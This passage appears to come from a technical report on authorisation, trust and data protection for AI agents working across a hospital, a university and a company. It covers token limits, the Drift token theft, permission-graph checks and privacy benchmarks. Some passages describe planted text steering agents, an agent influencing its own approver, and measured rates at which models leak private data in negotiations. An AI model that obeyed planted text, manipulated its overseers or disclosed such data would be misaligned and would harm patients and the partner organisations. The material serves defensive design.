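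A third approach is a common registry of approved agents. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, describes one that divides the work among several kinds of operator. A Registrar reviews an applicant's evidence. A central service called Root verifies the application and signs the accepted entry. Discovery nodes answer searches, and each may show only entries in the subject areas it is permitted to cover, such as manufacturing. A committee can decide which organisations fill these roles and record its decisions on a blockchain. A Registrar must both be listed as active in that record and hold a credential from Root.

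Two Registrars had registered 22,088 entries in the registry's public pilot. About three-quarters were MCP servers, which supply tools and data to agents, and 4,724 were agent services. Xu reports that a prototype rejected the invalid and unauthorised entries used to test it, but warns against treating the pilot's public statistics as evidence of performance. Registration doesn't give an agent access to anything, so the hospital would still have to decide what each agent may read.

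Segat's own proposal is a shared ledger, a record that many organisations hold in common and none can alter alone. Members would publish their keys on it and use a governance process to admit or remove one another. Each domain would read the ledger in advance, so agents wouldn't have to consult it for each request. Segat has not built the system or settled which ledger to use and what the rules for reaching agreement should be. A planned evaluation would compare the ledger with an ordinary web server, which is a sensible test because a web server would be much simpler to run.

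| Method | Who could lie? | What could happen if that party were compromised? | What exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keys exchanged in pairs** | The partner's issuer, about its own agents | An intruder could invent agents for that partner until every other organisation cut it off | A simulation of eight organisations |
| **Published keys (SPIFFE)** | The partner's issuer, about any program in its domain | An intruder could impersonate any of those programs | Software in live use, mainly within single organisations |
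| **Published hierarchy (OpenID Federation)** | An intermediary or trust anchor, about who belongs | With the anchor's key, an intruder could admit impostors across the federation | Live schemes for identity and banking |
| **Governed registry** | A Registrar about an applicant, or Root about what it has accepted | A false entry signed by Root could mislead every user | A prototype and a public pilot |
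| **Shared ledger** | A member about its own agents, or enough members acting together about who belongs | An intruder could use one member's key until the others removed it, but couldn't rewrite their entries | A design |

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the machine that runs an agent also reports the agent's model and instructions. An intruder who controls the machine can therefore falsify these reports, and only hardware-based attestation would make this harder.

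For three organisations, exchanging keys in pairs is enough. Staff can read each key's fingerprint over the telephone to check that nobody has substituted another key. A larger network would have good reason to publish keys or join a federation. A registry helps most when organisations need to find agents they don't already know, which the hospital doesn't need to do.

### What MCP and A2A provide today

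Agent communication protocols cover only part of this. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the 28 July 2026 version of MCP treats each server as a protected resource under OAuth. An agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, which helps prevent one server from using the token at another. The software uses information published by the server to find the right authorisation server, then checks that the reply comes from the expected issuer. The software can start with narrow permissions and request more when the server refuses an operation.

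These rules apply to one connection at a time. They don't carry the human principal's identity through a chain of agents or ensure that permissions narrow along the way. MCP also builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft.

A2A leaves more for organisations to decide, including whose credentials to recognise and what each agent may do. Segat notes that the protocol has no system of its own for managing identity and access. An agent's signed card lists the login methods it accepts, such as OAuth or certificates on both sides of the connection.

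*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compared two such arrangements against seven requirements, including tracing each action to a person and preventing authority from growing. An MCP server with OAuth, used within one organisation, met five at least partly. A hypothetical A2A link between two organisations with no common identity provider, policy vocabulary or log met none. Two organisations that added the six-step flow would do better. The hospital could therefore use either protocol to carry messages, but its agreement should specify which fields every token must contain and who checks them.

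### When authority changes during a task

A genuine, unexpired token can still grant permissions that have since changed. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer whose agent may spend up to $20,000. The buyer cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent is still working under the old limit. If it agrees to pay $15,000, the supplier can produce a valid token authorising the purchase, even though the buyer has a record of the lower limit.

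The remedy is to check the agent's authority again just before the deal becomes binding. The supplier's system requests the current limit from the buyer's system and keeps the signed response. The limit could still change between the response and the deal, but the buyer's system can prevent this by reserving the money when it responds, as a hotel reserves a sum on a guest's credit card.

Short expiry times help, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a token may still outlast its task. A token can instead stop working after a set number of uses or when the task ends. Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute, because people who get too many requests tend to grant broad permission just to stop them.

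The hospital could face the same problem even when no payment is involved. Suppose 20 patients withdraw from the study at noon, but the agent's token for their records lasts until 14:30. The records service should check each request against the current list of participants before it opens the file. The hospital runs both the list and the service, so this check takes little work and needs no help from the company.

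### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

The 2025 theft that let intruders into the security company Zscaler shows that one supplier's stolen tokens can expose many of its customers. Many companies had connected Salesloft's Drift chatbot to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. The thieves used Drift's tokens to copy data from those accounts between about 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce withdrew the tokens on 20 August. Google's threat researchers said they knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

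Some of the stolen data could have led to further break-ins. Cloudflare, another victim, found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied records. Customers and staff had exchanged them while solving technical problems. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and reported no sign of misuse.

The clearest evidence for a limit that worked comes from Okta, an identity software company. Someone tried to use a stolen token against its Salesforce account, but the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This restriction would not have helped if the thieves could have sent their requests from Drift's own servers.

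Other limits would probably have reduced the damage, though this is an inference from how tokens work:

- **Narrower scope** would have kept a chatbot that needed contact details from opening years of support cases.
- **Tokens tied to a private key** would have been useless to a thief who lacked the key. Drift would have needed to store the keys separately, ideally in hardware that doesn't release them.
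- **Shorter access** would have reduced the time available for copying. Many systems also issue a "refresh token" that obtains new access tokens, so a short expiry achieves little if a thief steals both.
- **A cap on volume** would have stopped or slowed bulk copying even with a valid token.

The hospital can set all of these limits itself. If it had connected its records to a tool such as Drift, it could have set them without waiting for Salesloft to improve its own security.

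### Four unsolved problems

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names four problems that remain open when a chain of agents crosses several organisations.

One problem is deciding which issuers to believe, and about which claims. A company can reasonably vouch that an agent belongs to it, but may not be able to vouch that the agent is competent to interpret an X-ray. A certificate could contain both claims under the same signature, and a hospital that has never dealt with the issuer has no standard way to judge the claim about competence.

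The two organisations also need to agree on a task's scope, meaning what it allows in both of their systems. The company might take "look for missed diagnoses" to include psychiatric notes, which the hospital keeps under a separate permission. Existing standards can carry detailed limits, but there is no common vocabulary for describing tasks. For now, people have to translate the task into something unambiguous, such as a list of record numbers and document types.

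Liability is also unresolved. Each organisation logs its own part of the chain, and the logs may conflict. The hospital's log might contain a valid request that is missing from the company's log, perhaps because someone stole the agent's key and used it. The parties can agree in advance what each must record and whose log prevails, but that agreement doesn't bind an organisation further along the chain that didn't sign it.

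The last problem is how to prove that a request is authorised without revealing the whole chain, which may expose employees' names or business relationships. *POLARIS* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that solves a simpler version of this problem. An issuer combines each fact about a credential's holder with a random number, computes a fingerprint of the result and signs the list of fingerprints. The holder later reveals only the facts each request requires, along with their random numbers, and the recipient recomputes the fingerprints to check them. The random numbers prevent the recipient from discovering a hidden fact by computing the fingerprint of every likely answer.

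Zhang and colleagues designed this for people and organisations that present their own credentials, not for chains of AI agents. A chain has several issuers, and a recipient might work out what each request concealed by combining what it learns from several of them. The hospital may also need to know after a breach which employee was behind a request. The company could give the hospital a code in place of the employee's name and promise in their agreement to identify the person if an investigation requires it.

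## Checking that combined permissions break no member's rules

A token can limit one agent to 50 records until 14:30, but it can't stop several links, each set up for a good reason, from combining into a route that one of the members would never have approved.

*The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1993) gives the example of a corporation that buys a research organisation. At the research organisation, Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but he can't read hers. At the corporation, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and can read his files. After the purchase, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. But if someone also gives Bob access to Diana's filing cabinet, Bob may be able to reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles.

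Gong and Qian propose two principles for joining systems safely:

- **Autonomy:** whatever a domain permits internally stays permitted after it joins.
- **Security:** whatever a domain forbids internally stays forbidden, including by indirect routes.

The autonomy principle prevents members from making the link safe by taking away access that people already have. A hospital would break this principle if, to join a research project, it barred doctors from records they use to treat patients.

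Both principles concern access within a single domain. New access between domains is allowed unless the parties expressly forbid it, so the university could reach a hospital file through the company without breaking either principle. The hospital therefore needs a list of forbidden access between domains. Gong and Qian's list blocks only direct access, so the hospital should insist on one that also covers indirect routes. Gong and Qian note that their check also works with such a list.

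### Two safe links that are unsafe together

Gong and Qian treat each account and its files as one point in a graph. An arrow from one point to another means that the first account can read the second's files. Indirect access is a path, or series of connected arrows, between two points.

Suppose domain A has three accounts. Account a1 can read a2, and a2 can read a3, so a1 can also reach a3. Access doesn't run in the other direction, so a3 can't read a2. Domain B has the same arrangement, with b1, b2 and b3. The members propose two links between the domains, which would let b3 read a2 and a3 read b2.

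| Links added | Paths that leave a domain and return | New access within a domain |
|---|---|---|
| b3 → a2 | None | None |
| a3 → b2 | None | None |
| Both | a3 → b2 → b3 → a2, and b3 → a2 → a3 → b2 | a3 can reach a2, and b3 can reach b2 |

With only the first link, B's accounts can reach into A, but no path leads back. The second link alone is safe for the same reason. Together they form a loop, and each domain has an account that can reach something the domain's own rules forbid. The members can keep either link but not both, and the graph offers no basis for choosing, since each link alone opens six new routes between accounts in different domains.

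The invented hospital project could run into the same trouble. Suppose the hospital's doctors review the agent's findings without knowing which diagnoses later tests confirmed, so that the answers don't sway them. A hospital statistician keeps the confirmed diagnoses. The statistician can read the reviewers' verdicts, but the reviewers can't read the statistician's files. The three organisations then set up three links:

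- The reviewers can read the files of the university's cluster operator, to collect the findings.
- The operator can read the company's test reports, to find out why jobs crash.
- The company's test team can read the statistician's files, to check the agent's error rate.

Any two of these links are safe together, but all three let a reviewer reach the confirmed diagnoses through the university and the company. The hospital is a party to only two of the links, so it could check both and find nothing wrong. One fix is the narrower arrangement in the inventory, in which the statistician sends the company a table of totals. The test team then doesn't need to read the files, which removes the loop.

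### How to check a set of links

Gong and Qian give a procedure that finds every violation of this kind:

1. Put all the domains' internal arrows and the proposed links into one graph, leaving out any link on the forbidden list.
2. Find every pair of points that a path connects.
3. For each domain, pick out the pairs that lie wholly inside it.
4. Compare them with the pairs that the domain's own arrows already connected. Any extra pair is a violation.

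In the example above, domain A originally allowed three pairs: a1 to a2, a1 to a3, and a2 to a3. With both links in place, the procedure finds a fourth, a3 to a2. The procedure doesn't have to test for autonomy, because it never removes an internal arrow.

The checking time grows at most with the cube of the number of accounts, so doubling the accounts makes the check take up to eight times as long. A thousand accounts need roughly a billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The members should repeat the check whenever anyone adds a link or changes an internal rule, since one new arrow inside a domain can complete a loop.

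If the proposed links fail the check, the members can start with no links and add them one at a time. They run the check after each addition and reject any link that breaks a rule. This is quick, and it always produces a safe set of links to which none of the rejected links could be added without breaking a rule.

However, the result depends on the order in which members add links. Suppose one broad link conflicts with each of ten narrow ones, and the ten don't conflict with one another. Members who add the broad link first end up with one link instead of ten. They should therefore start with the links the project needs.

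### Why finding the largest safe set is hard

With 30 proposed links there are more than a billion possible sets, and each extra link doubles the number. Gong and Qian proved that finding the largest safe set is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed set is safe and count its links, but no known method quickly finds the largest safe set in every case. The problem is hard because one link may belong to many loops, and the members can break a loop by removing any of its links. Starting with the link that breaks the most loops can lead to more cuts overall than starting with a different one.

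To prove this, Gong and Qian began with a known NP-complete problem, which is to remove as few arrows as possible from a network so that no loops remain. They turned each point in the network into a domain with two accounts, the first of which can read the second. Arrows into the point now lead to the first account, and arrows out of it leave from the second. Any loop lets a second account read the first, which its domain forbids. The largest safe set of links is therefore whatever remains after removing the fewest arrows, so a fast solution to either problem would solve the other. The proof needs only two accounts per domain, so the problem is hard even when each domain's rules are simple.

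No fast method can guarantee even to come within a fixed number of links of the best answer, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. Suppose a method always came within five links. Given six separate copies of the same problem as a single input, it would miss at most five links in total, so it would solve at least one copy perfectly.

The members also have to decide whether "largest" means the most links or the most access, counting indirect routes. In one of Gong and Qian's examples, dropping one link lets the members keep two others, but that link would have opened more access than the two together. Finding the set that opens the most access is also NP-complete.

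These results rule out a method that is fast in every case, but software can still solve many cases of a useful size. In *Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies*, Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues combined the access rules of three county offices that handle property tax. Their software translated the rules into almost 1,500 constraints and looked for the solution that kept the most access between offices. It removed five links and kept 102 cases in which a user could take on a role in another office. Members can give important links more weight so that the software removes less important ones first.

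Shafiq and colleagues also let a domain give up some internal access in return for more access to its partners. A county office might accept that, but a hospital should be much more reluctant, because the access it gives up could be a doctor's access to a patient's record.

### What members can check for themselves

If the links between members form no ring, members can check each linked pair instead of the whole network. Gong and Qian proved this for a star, where one central domain is linked to every other domain and the others aren't linked to each other. The whole star is safe if every linked pair is safe, because a path that leaves the centre for a partner can return only from that partner, and the check on that pair has already shown that the detour gives no new access. The same reasoning works for any tree, where the centre's partners can have further partners of their own. A star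 of ten members needs nine checks, and an eleventh member adds one more.

This property, called composability, fails when the links form a ring, as they do in the hospital project. The parties could fix this by sending the company's test reports to the university through a relay account at the hospital. The dangerous route would still exist at first, but the hospital could find it without seeing any arrangement between its partners. One of the hospital's two checks would have to fail, because either the reviewers would gain forbidden access to the relay account through the university, or the relay account would gain forbidden access to the statistician's files through the company. However, the hospital would have to handle all the traffic, and an intruder there could reach everyone.

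Checking even one pair of domains requires somebody to see both sides' rules. Shafiq and colleagues acknowledge that domains may not want to reveal them. A complete list of who can read what would show an attacker which accounts to steal, and a company may not want its customers to know how its teams work.

Shehab, Bertino and Ghafoor (2005), in *Secure Collaboration in Mediator-Free Environments*, avoid the need for a complete list by attaching the user's path to each request. The path names every role that the user has taken on since the session began, and signatures let each domain check that it is genuine. A domain that receives a request makes three checks:

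- It has agreed to the link that the request is using.
- Its forbidden list doesn't bar any role on the path from the one requested.
- Its own rules allow every one of its roles already on the path to reach the requested role.

Suppose a reviewer goes through the university and the company and then asks for the statistician's files. The hospital finds "reviewer" at the start of the path and refuses, using only its own rules. The company's test team can still use the same link for its own work. Shehab and colleagues consider this fairer than removing a link, which solves the problem for everyone by cutting off the members who were using it.

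But the path covers only one session. If the operator copies the confirmed diagnoses into the results folder on Monday and a reviewer opens the folder on Tuesday, the reviewer's path does not show where the information came from. To catch this, the members would have to track the data as well as the user.

### What a graph of permissions leaves out

The check can warn about routes that nobody could use. Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan, in *Reasoning About Secure Interoperation Using Soft Constraints*, point out that access in real systems doesn't always pass along a chain. A reviewer may be able to open the operator's results folder but not the test reports that the operator can read. When the check reports a violation, someone should therefore examine the route. Giving each folder its own point in the graph would reduce the false alarms but make the graph larger.

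Missed dangers are more serious. Some access requires two things at once, which a single arrow can't represent. Suppose one agent can read anonymous records that include the dates of hospital visits, and another can read an appointment list with names and dates. Neither can tell whose record is whose, but together they can match the dates. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. The mathematics isn't new, as Spera acknowledges, and the remedy is fairly simple, although somebody must first list the dangerous combinations. Software then starts with everything the agents have, adds whatever any combination makes possible, and repeats this until nothing new appears.

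Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% involved such joint requirements. This shows that the requirements are common but doesn't show that they often lead to harm. Spera has a commercial interest in the method, which is the subject of a provisional patent.

A member's rules may forbid holding certain permissions together. In Shafiq and colleagues' example, the county treasurer's office doesn't let one person act as tax assessment clerk and tax billing clerk at the same time, but links with the county clerk's office let a manager hold both sets of permissions at once. A check that only tests whether the manager can reach each role separately would miss this violation.

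Powers to change the system also belong in the graph. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed their own company's security protocol. The normal route to a protected action needed five independently controlled parts to cooperate, but a route that replaced a certificate needed only three. The hospital should therefore include anyone who can reset a password, replace a key or install an update. Gong and Qian's simple model assumes that permissions stay fixed. They note in *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (1996) that no algorithm can settle every case for access rules in general.

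AI agents add problems that a list of permissions can't capture. An agent that is allowed to read a patient's prescriptions but not their diagnosis may infer the diagnosis. It may repeat part of a record in a message to another agent that isn't allowed to read that record. An attacker may also plant text that persuades an agent to use a legitimate permission for the attacker's purpose. The check finds none of these problems because each access is allowed. The members could catch some of the repetition by treating every message channel as permission for the recipient to read the sender's files, but this would produce many more warnings and do nothing about inference or persuasion.

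### Extending the graph from access to influence

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) analyses which agents can influence one another. Its title adapts "least privilege", the long-standing rule that an account should have only the permissions its task requires. Parisel argues that this rule isn't enough for agents, because a reviewer could approve each agent's permissions separately and miss what the agents could do together.

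In this model, one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel assumes that messages carry influence both ways. An agent that only receives tasks can still send back results containing planted text.

The graph includes an influence arrow only if it connects sufficiently distant parts of the organisation. Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, much like an organisation chart, and defines the distance between two different resources as

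Distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, counting the top of the tree as zero. Sensitivity is a number from 1 to 2, taken from the more sensitive resource. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering belong to the same division, at depth 1. If the sensitivity is 1.75, the distance between a finance resource and an engineering resource is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Resources in different divisions share only the top of the tree, so at the same sensitivity their distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88.

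When one agent writes to something another reads, the model uses the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that exchange messages, it includes all their permitted actions. The security team chooses the threshold above which an arrow counts.

An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do itself, plus everything that the agents it can influence may do, whether it influences them directly or through others. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

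- No agent's effective autonomy covers a greater distance than a set budget.
- Someone has approved every influence arrow in the graph.
- No agents form a dangerous combination. An agent that grants access must not influence the agent that uses it, an agent must not influence its own approver, and influence must not connect areas that policy keeps apart.

In one of Parisel's cases, an agent requests a release, and a second agent decides whether to allow it after reading a queue of evidence that the first can write to. Both agents stay within the budget, at 0.22 against a limit of 0.5, but the model flags the pair because the requester can shape the evidence for its own request. The hospital would face this problem if the diagnostic agent asked for more records and a hospital agent decided by reading its explanation.

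Parisel has demonstrated the model only on an imaginary company with ten agents, not on a working system, and leaves the questions of how to set the limits and how accurate the warnings are to future work. The model also leaves out time, so it can't represent an approval that expires, and it treats reading a file and deleting it as equally far-reaching.

The distance threshold is a more basic weakness. In the example, the decider can also influence the requester, but the graph omits this because the distance between them is only about 0.01. For the same reason, an agent could manipulate an approver in its own department without appearing in the graph. A threshold of zero would include every such pair, though the security team would have more arrows to review.

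Parisel designed the tree for one enterprise, and it is awkward for a group of domains. If the hospital, university and company were three branches of one tree, resources in different organisations would always be between 0.5 and 1 apart. The example's threshold would then catch all influence between organisations, which is useful. But the diagnostic agent has to work in more than one organisation, so it would exceed the budget of 0.5 as soon as it used anything sensitive. The parties could raise the budget to 1, but that is the maximum distance between resources, so the budget would no longer limit anything.

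The hospital can still use the idea behind the model without the formula. For every decision an agent or staff member makes about access, it can list the sources they read and who can write to those sources. If the diagnostic agent can write to any of them, the hospital should have a person make the decision from a source the agent can't edit.

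## Sharing information and keeping its conditions attached

Permission checks can stop an agent from opening a record, but they don't affect copies that another organisation has already made. The hospital group in the invented project can cancel an access token in seconds, but those copies would remain, so it has to decide how much to disclose before it sends anything. The table lists its options, from the least disclosed to the most.

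| Level | What the company would receive | When this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes-or-no proof** | "This patient is over 65" | The task depends on a single fact |
| **Aggregate** | "The agent missed 12 of 400 cases" | The task concerns a group |
| **Model trained in place** | A model that has learned from records the company never sees | The company needs patterns too complex for a table |
| **Records with placeholders** | Medical details, with labels in place of names | The agent has to assess individual patients |
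| **Raw records** | Everything | The recipient has to know who the patient is |

### Proofs and totals

In a yes-or-no proof, someone the recipient trusts first signs a fact, such as a date of birth. The holder then computes a proof that the signed fact meets a condition, and the recipient checks the proof without seeing the fact. For example, Reid and colleagues describe an agent that certifies "sufficient funds" without revealing the account balance.

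ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme plan from a British research funding agency, describes this kind of cryptography as not yet practical for many applications, but usable for high-stakes tasks that need little computation. It is worth using only if the recipient doubts the sender; a company that already believes the hospital needs only a signed "yes".

Answers can still leak information if the recipient is allowed to keep asking questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so seven questions are enough to find any age from 0 to 127, and 20 can single out one patient in a million. A hospital should limit how many questions a recipient can ask about each patient.

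Aggregates have a similar weakness. Suppose the hospital reports that 12 of 40 patients at a clinic have HIV, and the next day reports 11 of 39. Anyone who knows which patient left can now work out that the patient has HIV, although they couldn't have done so from either report alone.

Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to each answer. It requires that, for any possible set of answers,

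Probability with the patient's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a count, the hospital can add noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, one patient's record changes any probability by at most about 11%, and the count is off by 10 on average. This hardly matters for a count of 5,000 but ruins a count of 12. The losses of privacy also add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each give a total ε of 1, at which one record could change a probability by a factor of 2.7. The hospital therefore has to set a total budget and stop answering when the company has used it up.

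### Training a model where the data are

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the same starting model to every member. Each member trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. The coordinator averages these changes, sends out the updated model and repeats the process.

The changes can themselves reveal data. Researchers showed in 2019 that they could sometimes reconstruct training images and text from such changes. Secure aggregation masks each member's contribution with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose three hospitals want to add up changes of 5, 7 and 3. The first and second agree on the random number 40, the second and third on 25, and the first and third on 10. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its change and the other subtracts it.

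| | True change | What the hospital sends |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 5 | 5 + 40 + 10 = 55 |
| Second hospital | 7 | 7 − 40 + 25 = −8 |
| Third hospital | 3 | 3 − 25 − 10 = −32 |
| **Total** | **15** | **15** |

The coordinator learns the total but none of the three changes. If there were only two members, each could subtract its own change from the total to find the other's. The finished model may also have memorised unusual records, so the agreement should restrict who can use it.

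Swift's fraud trial with 13 banks included two experiments (Swift, 2025). In one, the banks checked information about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In the other, they used federated learning to train a model on ten million artificial transactions, and it was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

"Twice as effective" could mean a rise from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%. Swift's announcement gives neither rate, nor the number of honest payments that the model wrongly flagged. Because the transactions were artificial, the experiment also couldn't show whether the method protects real customers or catches criminals who change their tactics. This limitation was planned, as Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) had already described the test environment as a place for prototypes with synthetic data. Swift intends to use real transactions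 in a second phase.

Drug companies have already used federated learning on real data. In the MELLODDY project, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten rival companies with more than 2.6 billion measurements between them trained models to predict how chemical compounds behave. Each company kept its measurements and the part of the model specific to its own tests to itself. All ten reported better predictions than their own data alone had given them, although the benefit of adding more data levelled off. This is stronger evidence than Swift's that federated learning can be useful between competitors, but it doesn't show whether the method protects personal privacy, because the data described chemical compounds.

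Five banks in Singapore have reportedly begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). If the pool holds raw transaction records, the banks can investigate new questions without training a new model, but a single breach could expose customers of every participating bank.

Federated learning would add little to the invented project because only the hospital group has patient records. The group could train a model on its own machines and send it to the company. Federated learning would become useful if several hospital groups joined.

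### A hospital record with placeholders

The diagnostic agent has to read individual records, but it doesn't need identifying details. Reid and colleagues recommend letting an agent work only with placeholders, such as CUSTOMER_ID. Separate software holds the real values and inserts only those that a particular recipient is allowed to have.

Here is how this would work for an invented patient:

1. The hospital's software replaces her name with a random label and her date of birth with an age range. It stores the label and the real values in a table that never leaves the hospital.
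2. The agent reads the altered record and writes, "PATIENT_K7QX92 may have coeliac disease. Her iron was low in three tests."
3. The agent sends this finding to a hospital doctor. The software checks that the doctor may see the patient's name and date of birth, then inserts them.
4. The software records who received which fields, but leaves the values out of its log.

| | Hospital's record | What the agent reads | What the doctor receives |
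|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Maria Keller | PATIENT_K7QX92 | Maria Keller |
| **Date of birth** | 3 March 1961 | Aged 60 to 69 | 3 March 1961 |
| **Bank account** | Account number | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Blood tests** | Low iron, three times | Low iron, three times | Low iron, three times |

The company's monitoring team isn't an authorised recipient, so its logs contain only the label. This partly solves the problem in the inventory, where passages from patient records went out with the logs.

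The software may still miss a name in a doctor's handwritten note. Even if it finds every name, a combination of other details can identify a patient, as *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) warns. For example, a town may have only one woman in her sixties with a particular rare disease. The hospital should therefore remove details that the agent doesn't need, such as the town, or make them less precise.

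Labels should be random rather than fingerprints of the real values. *Pincer* (2026) notes that a language model can reverse the fingerprints of common words because they were in its training data. Fingerprints of hospital numbers are no safer, since a computer can quickly try all ten million seven-digit numbers.

*BodhiPromptShield* (2026) recommends new labels for each task, since reusing a label shows that two documents concern the same person. It also warns that anyone who reads part of the table can recover the names in that part, and that an intruder with stolen credentials can use the software to restore names. A log would reveal such misuse only afterwards.

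Models sometimes invent placeholders. If placeholders were numbered, an agent that wrote PATIENT_18 instead of PATIENT_17 would attach a diagnosis to the wrong person. With long random placeholders, an incorrect one will almost certainly match nobody, so the software can reject it.

Placeholders can also make text harder for a model to interpret. *SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces real details with realistic false ones and restores the originals in the answer. This keeps sentences natural, but in a hospital a false name might belong to another patient, so an obvious label is safer. *CAMP* (2026) discards its table when a session ends, but the hospital has to keep its table until a doctor has reviewed the findings.

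### Separate contexts and labels that follow the data

Placeholders hide names, but the medical details can still reach the wrong partner. If the diagnostic agent works for two hospitals in the same context (the text a model has available when it writes), it may mention one hospital's records in a report to the other. Reid and colleagues explain that developers train most models to converse with one user rather than to track who may know what. They recommend a separate context for each partner or task. The agent's long-term memory needs the same separation, or its saved notes could carry one hospital's records into the other's context.

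A similar division can protect against planted text. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) splits an agent into one part that works with trusted data, including private information, and another that reads material an attacker might control and receives almost no private data. Planted text can still mislead the second part, but that part has little private data to reveal.

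Separate contexts don't help when a task has to combine data from several sources. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, stating who may receive it, and software carries the label through every step. The basic rule is

Permitted recipients of a result = recipients permitted by source 1 ∩ recipients permitted by source 2

Suppose a patient record may go to the hospital and the company, while a log from the cluster may go to the hospital and the university. A summary based on both may go only to the hospital. The same rule would fix the problem with path checks, which let reviewers open the confirmed diagnoses once the cluster operator had copied them into the results folder. The copy would keep the label that excludes reviewers, so the software would refuse to open it for them.

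The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) compared ways to protect data that agents handle. Only information-flow control addressed both the leaks that arise when an agent combines harmless pieces of data and the conclusions that somebody draws over a whole session. The survey calls it the most useful single control to adopt.

However, software can't determine which parts of its context a model used, so to be safe it has to apply every restriction in the context to the model's answer. An agent that has read documents from all three organisations might soon be unable to send anything to anyone. Separate contexts help prevent this by keeping unrelated restrictions apart. Reid and colleagues describe another approach, in which the agent writes a short program to process the data without reading it. A controlled interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks forbidden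 transfers.

Someone also has to decide when a restriction can end. For example, the hospital might approve a function that counts missed diagnoses and releases only the total. The agent shouldn't be able to approve such a function itself, since someone could plant text that tricks it into doing so.

### Conditions of use in European data spaces

Labels work across organisations only if the recipient's software interprets and enforces them. European data spaces are meant to provide common rules for this. A data space is a network in which organisations offer data to one another while each keeps control of its own systems. Members use software called connectors to publish offers, agree on terms and arrange transfers.

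The terms can be machine-readable. The Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard from 2018, expresses them as permissions, prohibitions and duties. The terms of the invented project's agreement might become:

- **Permission:** the company may use these records to look for missed diagnoses until 30 June.
- **Prohibition:** the company may not pass them on or train a model on them.
- **Duty:** the company must delete them within seven days of the end date.

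The hospital's connector can refuse a request that arrives on 1 July or states a different purpose, but it can't verify that the stated purpose is true. It also can't control a copy once the company has it. The company's own connector could delete the file on time, but the company's administrators control that connector, and an employee might already have pasted the records into a spreadsheet. The conditions are then useful in a dispute as evidence of what the company promised, but they don't stop anyone from breaking them.

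Enforcement is stronger if no copy of the records leaves the hospital. Under the European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, researchers will have to analyse health records inside secure environments and may download only results without personal data. Most of the relevant rules apply from 2029. The hospital could do the same by letting the agent run on machines it controls. If the agent has to run on the university's cluster, protected hardware can help keep the cluster's operators from seeing the records.

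### How often agents disclose private data

An agent that has legitimate access to private data may reveal it in conversation. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested this with 12 invented users who wanted help with travel, property or insurance. Each user's assistant could read personal emails, medical details and financial records. It negotiated with a service provider's agent, which gave a plausible reason for requesting private information.

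One request concerned a house buyer whose wife's parents visited every month from Vancouver. The assistant needed to say only that the buyer wanted space for guests. The provider's agent asked for details of the visits, supposedly to find the best room layout.

There were 611 such attempts to obtain private data. In the travel tasks, which all seven models took, the success rate ranged from 28% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89% against GPT-5. Models that did the task better often leaked more. Attempts also succeeded more often when the information was relevant to the task. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away excessive detail about useful facts in 94% of attempts, related but unnecessary facts in 83%, and unrelated facts in 58%. A medical agent may therefore be most likely to reveal too much about medical matters.

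Telling agents to be discreet helps only a little. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested agents in negotiations and found that explicit instructions about what was private reduced leaks by 4.1 percentage points for one model and 5.4 for another. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents. OpenAI's models violated privacy 45% of the time, and leaks stayed above 37.8% even with privacy instructions. Agents were eight times as likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. The paper compares the 45% with a rate of 20% in single exchanges, but the 20% comes from a different benchmark, so social pressure may not explain the whole difference.

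Checking only an agent's final answer can miss most leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models from about 2024 in 1,000 scenarios where one agent coordinated others. Private data appeared in 27% of final outputs, but the figure rose to 69% when the count included messages between agents and their shared memory. If the invented company's agent had helper agents, the hospital would need to inspect their messages too.

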